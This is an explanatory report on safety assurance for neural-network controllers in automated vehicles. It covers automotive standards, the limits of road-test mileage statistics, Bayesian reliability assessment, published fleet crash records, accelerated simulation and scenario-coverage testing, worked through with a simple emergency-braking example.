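# Assuring neural-network controllers in automated vehicles: test coverage, formal checks, legibility and diagnosis

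## What is a learned controller, and why do ordinary software safety methods not fit it?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is on. Its makers design it for an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it has to work. Much of its software is conventional code. The rest consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules a programmer wrote. A learned component is usually a neural network, which computes its output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training program adjusts the network's numerical settings, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. A learned controller is a learned component whose output steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle, or chooses its path.

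The methods car makers developed for safety-critical software before neural networks arrived assume that engineers write down what the software must do, check the code against that specification, and base every test on a written requirement. For a learned controller, the specification is often missing or incomplete, and the "code" is a list of perhaps millions of numbers that nobody can check by reading.

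### Where learning sits in the vehicle

The older way to build an ADS is as a pipeline. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar (laser-ranging) signals into a description of the surroundings. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning picks a path, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Any of these stages can use learning. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the pipeline gives each module a clear objective and that people can more or less interpret its failures. They also note a drawback, which is that engineers may tune a perception module for detection scores that have little to do with good planning.

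Perception is the hardest stage to specify. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) concludes that people can only partly define a category such as "pedestrian" with rules and need examples for the rest. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues), the report of an expert seminar held in April 2024, describes the same gap. Safety requirements concern objects, but a network processes pixels, and how to map objects to pixels is an open problem. Prediction is difficult for a different reason. Recordings supply the right answers automatically, because they show what the other car did next, but each recording shows only one of the several things the car might reasonably have done.

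Later stages of the pipeline take simpler inputs, such as positions, speeds and distances, and engineers can write requirements for them as geometry or physics. The seminar's participants reported successful experiments with formal verification on decision-making and path-planning components. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated range. The participants thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible because the problem has too many dimensions, so their judgement presumably applies less to a small network with two or three inputs. Such networks exist in low-level control, at the bottom of the pipeline. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance.

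End-to-end driving replaces the separate stages with one trained network that maps sensor data to a planned path or to control commands. Guan and colleagues trace the idea from ALVINN, an early network that turned road images into steering commands, through PilotNet, which learned the same task from human demonstrations and steered a car on real roads. An engineer can inspect the pixels that enter such a network and the steering angle it produces, but the network may have no internal value for "distance to the car ahead" to check against a requirement about distance. Many newer designs keep such quantities. UniAD, for example, still produces detections, tracks and maps before it produces a plan, though its designers train all of them to serve that plan. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) separates designs of this kind from those with no explicit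 perception task, a difference that matters more to a safety engineer than the label "end-to-end".

A controller also works in a closed loop, where each output changes the next input, unlike a detector labelling a set of photographs, where a mistake on one does not affect the next. If a steering network lets the car drift slightly off line, it soon receives views of the road that were rare in its training data. Guan and colleagues describe how the errors can compound until the car leaves its route or hits something.

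### A small example: emergency braking

Most of the difficulties already appear in a controller with two inputs. It receives the gap d to a stationary obstacle, from 0 to 100 m, and the vehicle's speed v, from 0 to 30 m/s, and it decides whether to brake fully. The brakes slow the car at 8 m/s² and take 0.2 s to act. A car at speed v needs v²/(2 × 8) = v²/16 metres to stop, and covers another 0.2v metres during the delay. The controller must therefore brake fully once

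d ≤ v²/16 + 0.2v.

The threshold is 8.25 m at 10 m/s, 29 m at 20 m/s, and 62.25 m at 30 m/s. A little more than a fifth of all combinations of gap and speed require braking.

The formula is a complete specification. It also serves as a test oracle, a procedure that decides for any input whether the output was right. Real driving tasks rarely have such an oracle. Now suppose an engineer replaces the formula with a small network trained on recorded combinations of gap, speed and the correct decision. The task is unchanged and the formula can still be used to check the answers, so the example can show which problems come from the learning itself.

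### The V model, and hazards without a fault

The main standard for safety-critical electronics in cars is ISO 26262. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the second edition, published in 2018, as still the baseline for production vehicles. The standard covers functional safety, meaning hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers first list the hazardous events and rate each by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs, and how well the driver could control it. The controllability rating fits an ADS poorly, because no driver is standing by to take control. Together, the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. The engineers then derive safety goals from the hazards and refine them into functional, technical and finally software requirements.

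Development then follows the V model. The left arm runs down from requirements through architecture to individual units of code, and the right arm runs back up through unit tests and integration tests to tests of the whole vehicle. Each kind of test corresponds to a document at the same level on the left. For the braking controller, the safety goal might be that the car never hits a visible stationary obstacle because it failed to brake. The formula would be the software requirement, and one unit test would feed in 20 m/s and 28 m and check for full braking. If that test fails, the engineer traces it back to the requirement and to the few lines of code that implement it.

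ISO 26262 does not set a target failure rate for software. According to Salay and Czarnecki, it relies on the principle that if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure falls to an acceptable level. They count 83 methods in Part 6, the part on software, from coding guidelines to test-coverage metrics, with stronger recommendations at higher ASILs. Confidence in the software therefore depends on developers following a process that suits it.

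A vehicle can also be dangerous when nothing in it has broken. Suppose the braking controller implements its formula perfectly, but the road is wet and the tyres allow only 5 m/s². At 20 m/s the car now needs 44 m to stop, including the delay. The controller brakes at 29 m, as the formula specifies, and the car hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as SOTIF, covers hazards of this sort. It concerns "functional insufficiencies", which may lie in the specification, as with the wet road, or in performance, as with a distance sensor that meets its data sheet but still detects the obstacle late in fog. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes these as "hazards arising from correct but inadequate function". SOTIF also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but it leaves faults already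 covered by ISO 26262 to that standard. It applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings, so it doesn't cover the AI-tuned engine control unit.

Most errors of a learned component fall under SOTIF, because the answer is wrong even though the processor multiplies correctly and no weight is corrupt. The draft of SOTIF that Salay and Czarnecki examined in 2018 relied on hazard analysis, vehicle tests and field tests. It had no counterpart to the detailed software methods of Part 6, which were written for programmed code and its faults. The draft therefore gave little guidance on how to build learned components.

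### What training does to the chain

In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (2016), Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner list five obstacles, including the conflict between the V model and inductive learning, the derivation of a general rule from examples. On their account, the training set is in effect the requirements, and the learned rule is the design. Engineers can check the training algorithm and the code that runs the network as they would any other software. But both are general-purpose, and only the data makes the result a pedestrian detector rather than, say, a parcel sorter. Engineers could write requirements for collecting the data, but Koopman and Wagner argue that someone would still have to show that the collection plan leads to safe driving.

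The usual substitute for the right arm of the V is to hold back part of the data and test the trained network on it. This test is informative only if the held-back data differ from the training data in everything except the features that matter. Koopman and Wagner give the example of a pedestrian detector whose training images include few or no people in wheelchairs. The network may learn a rule that amounts to "upright figure on two legs". Reviewers looking through thousands of images are unlikely to notice what is missing, and a validation set gathered in the same way has the same gap. This is known as the "black swan" problem. Someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white, and seeing more white swans strengthens the mistake. Waiting for rare cases to appear on the road is impractical for the strictest failure-rate targets, which would take on the order of a billion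 hours of driving to confirm.

The braking network can fail in the same way. Suppose its recordings contain no speed above 20 m/s, and the learned threshold increases linearly beyond that speed, with the slope it had at 20 m/s. At 30 m/s, the network then commands braking 56 m from the obstacle instead of 62.25 m. The car covers 6 m during the delay, has 50 m left for a stop that needs 56.25 m, and hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. Tests on held-back data from the same recordings would show no error.

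Salay and Czarnecki reach much the same conclusion. They argue that a specification is valuable in a safety argument because it covers a potentially infinite set of cases, whereas a training set covers only the cases it contains, with no guarantee that these represent the rest. Successful training doesn't count as verification either, because the training procedure forces the network to fit its training set. They add that the dangerous cases are often rare. Recordings of ordinary driving would contain very few moments where the braking formula applies, because people brake sooner. Traffic may also change over the years, so that the data no longer represent it.

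Repairs to a learned controller are also harder to verify. A programmer can correct one function in conventional code without changing the others, so earlier test results for those keep much of their value, whereas retraining a network on corrected data may change every weight. Koopman and Wagner warn that a small change in the data can produce a dramatically different rule, so the new network needs to be validated again, with new data. Such retraining is now routine. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the "data flywheel", in which developers repeatedly collect wrong outputs from vehicles in use, relabel them, retrain the network and redeploy it. Each cycle may well improve the controller, but under the V model it also produces a new design.

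### How much of ISO 26262 is left

Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure how much each of two obstacles limits the use of the verification and testing methods in Part 6: the lack of a specification, and "non-interpretability", meaning that people cannot read the model. Verification here means checking a design against the stage before it, by inspection, walkthrough or analysis, and testing means running the software. For each method, they set C to 1 if engineers could still apply it under a given obstacle, and to 0 otherwise. They weighted C by R, which is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. The score is ΣCR/ΣR, averaged over the four ASILs.

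| Condition | Share of verification methods left | Share of testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, unreadable model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The braking network belongs in the second row. It has a perfect specification, and almost all the tests still apply to it, but three quarters of the other checks do not. A pedestrian detector built as a deep network has both problems, and the scores don't cover that combination. The figures rest on the two authors' judgement of which methods apply, and a method can apply but still find very little.

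Code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests has run, is one method that fits neural networks poorly. In ordinary code, an untested branch may hide a mistake. A typical network passes every input through the same multiplications, so a single image can exercise nearly all of the code and reveal almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) lists source-code inspection and structural coverage among the ISO 26262 practices that need special treatment for networks. In six workshops held for the study, engineers from Swedish vehicle companies asked what would count as sufficient coverage of a deep network, but had no answer. The engineers were also unsure whether the standard should treat a network as one software unit or as a larger component. The paper concludes that ISO 26262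 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks), and that closing the gap probably requires new standards rather than amendments.

Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners in 2017. Of these, 29 said their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate machine-learned features, and only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. The convenience sample included 20 people from the car industry and nobody who claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so the survey shows little more than how safety engineers felt at the time.

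A new document, ISO/PAS 8800, followed in December 2024 and extends both ISO 26262 and SOTIF to AI. It defines a separate life cycle for datasets, with requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, which nearly reproduces the V model for data. An annex covers how to identify software units inside a neural network, one of the questions raised at the Swedish workshops. The document's introduction states that the range of applications and the pace of change rule out detailed requirements for process or product, so it offers principles from which each project builds its own argument. Koopman and Wagner's objection still applies, because someone must show that the dataset requirements are the right ones. Abbaspour and colleagues want engineers to treat data as no less safety-critical than code. They find that existing surveys often don't show concretely how to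 trace a safety goal to a measurable property of a dataset. A third edition of ISO 26262 is expected to adapt Part 6 to machine learning. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) put its release in 2027.

### Coverage, legibility and diagnosability

Arguments about "trust" in a learned controller often confuse three properties. Test coverage is the share of a defined set of items, such as lines of code, traffic situations or neurons, that the tests have exercised. A coverage figure is meaningless unless those items are specified. Legibility, a term Koopman and Wagner use, is how well people can understand the rule the controller follows. Diagnosability is how well engineers can trace a failure to its cause and then show that a repair has removed it.

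A component can be legible but poorly tested. Suppose the braking formula is three lines of code that any engineer can follow, but the speed sensor reports kilometres per hour instead of the metres per second the code expects. At 20 m/s the code receives 72, computes a threshold of 338 m, and brakes hard on an empty road. Someone who reads only those three lines will find them correct, but a single test drive would expose the mistake.

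In the reverse case, engineers have tested a network at every combination of gap in whole metres and speed in whole metres per second, 3,131 in all. It passes every test except the one at 40 m and 24 m/s, where it fails to brake even though the gap is below the 40.8 m threshold. The tests cover the chosen grid completely, and the engineers know exactly which input fails. They do not know why, because the output depends on all the weights together and no single weight is wrong. They can add examples around the failing point and retrain, after which the network may pass all 3,131 tests. But the tests cannot show whether the defect is gone or has moved between the grid points, for example to 40.5 m and 24.3 m/s.

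Legibility would help with the diagnosis, but an engineer who understands a rule completely may still be unable to explain a crash if the vehicle kept no record of the inputs. Troubitsyna and colleagues report that their seminar raised, but did not settle, the related question of whether engineers must identify the root cause of a failure or only be able to reproduce it.

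## How much driving would show that the vehicle is safe?

Engineers who cannot interpret a learned controller or prove it safe can still put the vehicle on the road and count its crashes. This requires no specification and no knowledge of how the network works internally. However, the vehicle must drive a long way, because the worst crashes are rare even among poor drivers, and a short record without one is almost no evidence that the vehicle is safe.

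### Miles without a failure

Let r be the highest failure rate per mile that anyone would accept. If failures happen independently and at a constant rate, their number over n miles follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. A vehicle whose true rate is r then has a probability of e^(−rn) of driving n miles without a failure, and a worse vehicle has a smaller one. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below r, engineers need a distance at which a vehicle with rate r would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

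e^(−rn) = 1 − C, and therefore n = −ln(1 − C)/r.

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the vehicle must drive about three times the average distance between failures at the limiting rate. The 95% describes the test, which would pass a vehicle with the unacceptable rate r one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the vehicle is safe.

Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to safety* (2016). According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they found that showing a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving at 25 mph day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to 435 million miles, and a second to 578 million.

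Showing an improvement over human drivers takes much more driving. If an ADS's true death rate is 20% below the human average, it would cause about 44 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with about 55 at the human rate. A count of 44 typically varies by chance by roughly its square root, 6.6, so a gap of 11 is barely enough for 95% confidence, and a test of this length would fail to show the improvement about half the time. A four-in-five chance of showing it requires about 11 billion miles. If the improvement is only 5%, the same chance requires more than 200 billion miles.

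Kalra and Paddock also estimated that showing a vehicle is safe would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles of driving, which would have taken the fleets of the time tens and sometimes hundreds of years. No developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles by then. They concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence, at least for deaths and injuries.

### The billion-hour problem

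Aviation engineers faced the same problem earlier. A common target for life-critical systems is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Under the formula, demonstrating this takes about 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, which is about 340,000 years for one machine or 340 years for a thousand.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined and rejected two ways to avoid this much testing. The first, reliability growth modelling, fits a curve to the failures that engineers find and fix over time, then extrapolates it, but it also needs too much testing when failure rates are this low. The second is redundancy. Suppose two teams write separate versions of a program, and each version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both versions fail in the same hour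 is one in 10 billion, and 300,000 hours of testing would be enough to check each version. But to confirm that the failures are independent, engineers would have to measure how often both versions fail together, which would again require the billion-hour test. The same objection applies to an ADS with separate camera and lidar channels, because heavy fog may cause both to fail.

In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Bev Littlewood similarly finds that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

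### Assumptions behind the count

The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), says RAND's argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". He accepts RAND's conclusion when the only evidence is accident-free distance. But keeping either the system or its use constant is difficult, and the formula also requires failures to be independent.

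The miles must resemble the driving that the claim is about. The braking network in the earlier example went wrong only above 20 m/s, so it could cover any distance in slow city traffic without revealing the fault. The published comparisons for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, leave out freeways, and its record on city streets had no bearing on California's decision to bar its vehicles from freeways in November 2026. The ban followed a string of incidents, and Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere, according to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*.

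Crashes are not independent when one cause produces several of them. Every vehicle in a fleet runs the same network, so a storm or an unusual road layout may make many of them fail at once. If failures come in groups of five on average, there are only a fifth as many separate chances to see one, and the 275 million miles needed become almost 1.4 billion. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) discuss ways to drop the independence assumption.

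The least realistic condition is that the software stays unchanged. Strictly, each update resets n to zero, because the new version has driven no miles. Carrying the whole count forward assumes that no update makes the vehicle worse, which is hard to defend for a network that engineers keep retraining. The sensible answer must lie between the two, and finding it requires measuring how closely the new version resembles the old.

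### What prior evidence can buy

Bayesian inference can include such judgements. An assessor begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the vehicle's possible failure rates, and updates it with evidence from driving. A prior chosen for mathematical convenience may be more optimistic than anyone intended or can justify. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses a variant called conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

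In a simple version, the assessor has a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some very good value ε, and wants to reach confidence c that it is no higher than the required value p. The least favourable prior puts the whole of θ exactly at ε and all the remaining probability just above p. After n miles without a failure, the confidence is

c = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)].

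Let p be 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε a tenth of that. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the vehicle's death rate is no higher than ε needs about 76 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that it is no higher than p. That is little more than a quarter of RAND's distance. An assessor who starts out 50% sure needs about 300 million miles, which is more than RAND's figure, and one who is already 95% sure needs none.

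The saving in that last case comes entirely from the initial belief, which somebody has to justify with evidence about the design. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, say that prior knowledge brings substantial advantages "if the AV design allows strong expectations of safety before road testing". For conventional software, such expectations may come from inspections and proofs. Salay and Czarnecki found that most of the corresponding checks do not apply to an unreadable model, so θ is likely to be smallest for learned controllers, where a large value would help most.

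The simple version also stops working after one death. The least favourable prior could then place θ at a rate of exactly zero, and because the death rules out that rate, no confidence would remain. To continue, the assessor must also name the lowest rate the vehicle could plausibly have.

The same kind of reasoning shows how updates can reduce confidence. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of the original version and 99% sure that each update makes nothing worse. In the worst case the doubts add up, leaving the assessor only 85% sure after ten updates, unless evidence from the later versions raises that figure.

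### The fleet record

The distances driven have grown considerably since 2016. According to Waymo's Safety Impact page, the company's vehicles had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026. The page's crash counts come from reports that every ADS operator must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and they include crashes where someone else was at fault.

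Waymo calculates the human baseline from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. It gives more weight to the areas where its own vehicles drive most, and it raises the benchmark for injury crashes to account for the 32% that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police. It counts vehicles involved in crashes for both groups, because counting crashes for humans and vehicles for Waymo would make Waymo's crash rate look almost twice as high relative to human drivers as it is.

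Waymo plots 95% intervals in its charts. The 95% intervals below were calculated by applying the exact Poisson method to the counts implied by its published figures, assuming no uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome, 271.3 million miles | Expected at human rate | Waymo | Reduction, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury reported | 1,023 | 182 | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 436 | 79 | 77–86% |
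| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 85–99% |

Chance can't explain differences of this size. A biased baseline might explain part of them, and the intervals don't account for such bias. For example, nobody has a good margin of error for the 32% correction, but without that correction the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The adjustment for location is harder for outsiders to judge. Waymo's injury rate varies only between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles across cities, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the claimed benefit in each city depends mostly on the benchmark. Waymo also acknowledges that it cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

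The main independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives in operators' reports from 2021 to 2024 to decide which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, 22% met that standard, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Sixty-four of these involved a driverless Waymo, over about 50 million miles of driving.

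Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxis and 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. With only 64 events, the 68% reduction has a range of about 60% to 76% from chance alone. The reduction was 81% for injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. Results varied more between cities. IIHS found a rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

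The study judged the crashes independently but relied on mileage supplied by Waymo. No other company publishes its driverless miles, so nobody can compute a crash rate for the rest of the industry. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) tried to include every operator by comparing the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. But 455 of the 456 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that met the strictest definition of driverless operation involved Waymo vehicles.

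Jang also measured a bias that favours the robotaxis: about half of the driverless vehicles that crashed were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving an ADS caused an injury, against 66% of those involving human drivers. The ADS share rises to 44% when only occupied vehicles are counted, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap. These figures describe how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo answers that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is persuasive about the overall direction, but an unknown part of the injury figure may still come from empty cars.

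The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers and old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with claims for cars that have modern driver assistance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than those cars and 92% fewer than drivers overall. Comparing with newer cars therefore narrows the gap very little. Comparing with attentive, sober drivers might narrow it more, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

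The zero-failure formula applies almost directly to Tesla's much shorter record. *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026), a Russian-language news item, summarises the company's first robotaxi safety report, which covers 5 million km driven by 18 October 2026 with no injury crash and no airbag deployment. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had nine injuries and four airbag crashes over the same distance. A record with no events rules out, at 95% confidence, any rate that would be expected to produce more than three. Tesla can therefore claim an airbag rate below three quarters of the human one and, if each injury came from a separate crash, an injury rate below a third. Both claims depend on Tesla's own estimate of the human rates.

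### Deaths, new cities and new software

Waymo makes no separate claim about deaths, because it considers its mileage too small. At RAND's national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas, and the Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The published mileage excludes Dallas. With two fatal crashes in the remaining areas, the 95% upper bound is 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, about twice RAND's figure. The national rate is also only a rough comparison for city driving, because it includes rural roads and freeways.

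RAND's estimate of billions of miles was for demonstrating a small improvement, and a large one would take far fewer. If Waymo's vehicles reduce deaths by 80%, about as much as they reduce injury crashes, then 600 million miles would have roughly an 85% chance of demonstrating a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo (2026) reported a total of just over 220 million miles at the end of March. At about 50 million more miles a quarter, the fleet would reach 600 million in early 2028. However, that total would combine miles driven by every software version since the service began.

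A fleet that is new to a city may not have driven enough miles to show whether it has fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparison for this reason. Atlanta now has 8.6 million miles, and the Safety Impact page lists it with 100% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. But human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance, so a fleet no safer than they are would still have a 15% chance of having none. Los Angeles also shows a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had ten such crashes there, so the result is unlikely to be chance. Atlanta's miles are already enough to show a difference in ordinary injury crashes, with about 7 where human drivers would have had 56.

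New software raises much the same problem as a new city. An update can reach the whole fleet, as did a recent correction for police hand signals described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. If Waymo replaced its software every month, each version would cover about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over that distance, which is ample for a comparison. The expected number of serious injuries is between three and four, so a month's driving would be very informative only if there were none. The expected number of deaths is about 0.2. All of this evidence also arrives after the new version is already on public roads. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that accurate measurement might be impossible until a great many vehicles were in use. Waymo describes its crash record as retrospective validation and bases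 each release on separate tests.

### Making rare events common

Simulation offers a way to gather evidence before release, but an ordinary simulation of traffic is as uneventful as traffic. Accelerated testing makes the dangerous situations more frequent and then corrects the result for having done so. The correction is a standard statistical technique called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of a traffic situation x on real roads and q(x) its probability in the simulator. Each simulated crash then counts not as 1 but as p(x)/q(x), and the average over all N simulated encounters,

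(1/N) Σ crash(x) · p(x)/q(x),

is an unbiased estimate of the real crash rate per encounter. Here crash(x) is 1 if the vehicle crashed and 0 if it did not.

Suppose the car ahead brakes violently in one encounter in a million, and the ADS then crashes one time in five. On real roads, engineers would need 500 million encounters to see a hundred crashes. If the simulated car ahead brakes violently in one encounter in ten, they see a hundred crashes in 5,000 encounters and give each a weight of 0.00001 to correct for the more frequent braking. This gives the same estimate, one crash in 5 million encounters, with a hundred-thousandth of the driving.

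Choosing q is hard because real traffic involves many vehicles over many seconds, and most dangerous combinations are not obvious in advance. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to find these combinations using reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour by trial and reward. They discarded the uneventful stretches of driving so that the training concentrated on critical moments. They tested a real automated car on closed tracks among simulated traffic and reported that evaluation ran a thousand to a hundred thousand times faster.

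A speed-up of that order would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000. But three conditions must hold. The simulator has to reproduce the vehicle's behaviour, and p(x) has to be right, since a tenfold error in how often drivers brake violently becomes a tenfold error in the crash rate. And q must cover every situation in which this particular vehicle fails. If the network cannot detect wheelchairs and the simulator contains none, the sum omits those failures and the estimate will be too low, even though it looks precise.

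*TeraSim* (2025) shows that large-scale simulation is useful but still limited. The study tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic over 936 hours. It estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times its figure for an average human driver. The simulator gave Autoware's planning module the true positions of all surrounding objects, so perception errors could not cause a crash. The crash rate was also easy to measure because Autoware crashed about every 240 miles. A harder test of the method would be predicting the crash rate of a fleet like Waymo's, where engineers could compare the estimate with hundreds of millions of real miles.

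## What would minimum coverage of driving situations be?

A crash rate, on the road or in a simulator, reflects the situations the vehicle happened to meet. Engineers can also list the situations the vehicle has to handle and measure test coverage against that list. The measured coverage depends heavily on which situations they include and how finely they divide them.

### Turning a driving domain into tests

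The list starts from the ODD. ISO 34503, part of the ISO 3450x series on scenario-based testing, gives a common way to describe an ODD through attributes such as weather, lighting and road type. ISO 34504, from the same series, supplies tags for labelling scenarios, which are descriptions of a traffic situation and how it unfolds. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) suggests using the two standards together.

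Scenarios can be described at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a stationary car blocks the lane ahead". A logical scenario adds parameters and their ranges, such as a gap of 0 to 100 m and a speed of 0 to 30 m/s. A concrete scenario gives every parameter an exact value, such as 28 m and 20 m/s, and is the only kind that can be run. The levels come from United Nations guidance on assessing automated vehicles. *Tests and Audit Requirements*, by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, adopts them for PRISSMA, a French research project on approving AI-based road vehicles that ran from 2021 to 2024.

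A team can review a few dozen functional scenarios in an afternoon, but a single logical scenario contains infinitely many concrete ones because the gap, for example, could be 28 m, 28.01 m or any other value in its range. To get a finite number, engineers divide each range into intervals and use one test to represent each combination of intervals. This assumes that a controller that passes the test would also pass at nearby values.

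For the braking controller, steps of 1 m and 1 m/s give 100 × 30 = 3,000 cells, which a simulator could test in a day. Adding road friction, slope and vehicle load, with 20 levels each, raises the number of cells to 3,000 × 20 × 20 × 20, or 24 million. At ten seconds per test, one simulator would need more than seven years. Halving the step size for all five factors multiplies the total by 32, to 768 million cells for the single scenario of one car approaching one stationary obstacle.

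Régnier and colleagues point out that a coarse grid can miss critical cases that fall between its values, while a fine one needs more computing power than anyone can sustain. One remedy is to concentrate on the border between success and failure. They report a simulation method that first maps where a vehicle fails and then picks out the scenarios with both successful and failed neighbours. In their example, almost a third of all scenarios lay on the border, because the space had so many dimensions. The saving is much larger with two inputs, where the threshold of the braking formula passes through only 91 of the 3,000 cells.

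Another way to keep the count finite is to simplify the world. PRISSMA's researchers built a formal model of a car and two moving obstacles on a map of ten squares by ten. In less than a minute, a computer listed all 27,168 states the model could reach and the 50,719 transitions between them. Software can then generate a set of tests that exercises every transition. This coverage is complete, but only for a world in which traffic moves from square to square.

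### Covering pairs instead of everything

Combinatorial testing requires only that every combination of t values, taken from any t different factors, occurs in at least one test. With t = 2, the tests must cover all pairs. Suppose engineers describe a driving situation by ten factors with four values each. Covering every complete combination would take 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 tests. But there are only 45 ways to choose two factors, with 16 value pairs for each, so there are 720 pairs to cover. Each test covers 45 pairs, so at least 16 tests are necessary, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough.

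The smaller test set can miss failures that need three or more factors together. Suppose the braking controller has a safety margin and brakes fully 40 m from an obstacle when the car travels at 20 m/s. A damp road, worn tyres and a downhill slope each take 1 m/s² off the normal braking of 8 m/s². With any two of them, the car still brakes at 6 m/s² and stops in 37.3 m, including the delay. With all three, it brakes at 5 m/s², needs 44 m, and hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. Tests can cover every pair of these conditions without combining all three.

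The chance that a test set includes such a combination by luck can be found by counting. The table uses the same ten factors and assumes 30 tests. The last column is an upper limit, which the tests reach only if they never repeat a combination.

| Values that must occur together | Combinations to cover | Covered by one test | Most that 30 tests can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 45 | 100% |
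| 3 | 7,680 | 120 | 47% |
| 4 | 53,760 | 210 | 12% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 0.003% |

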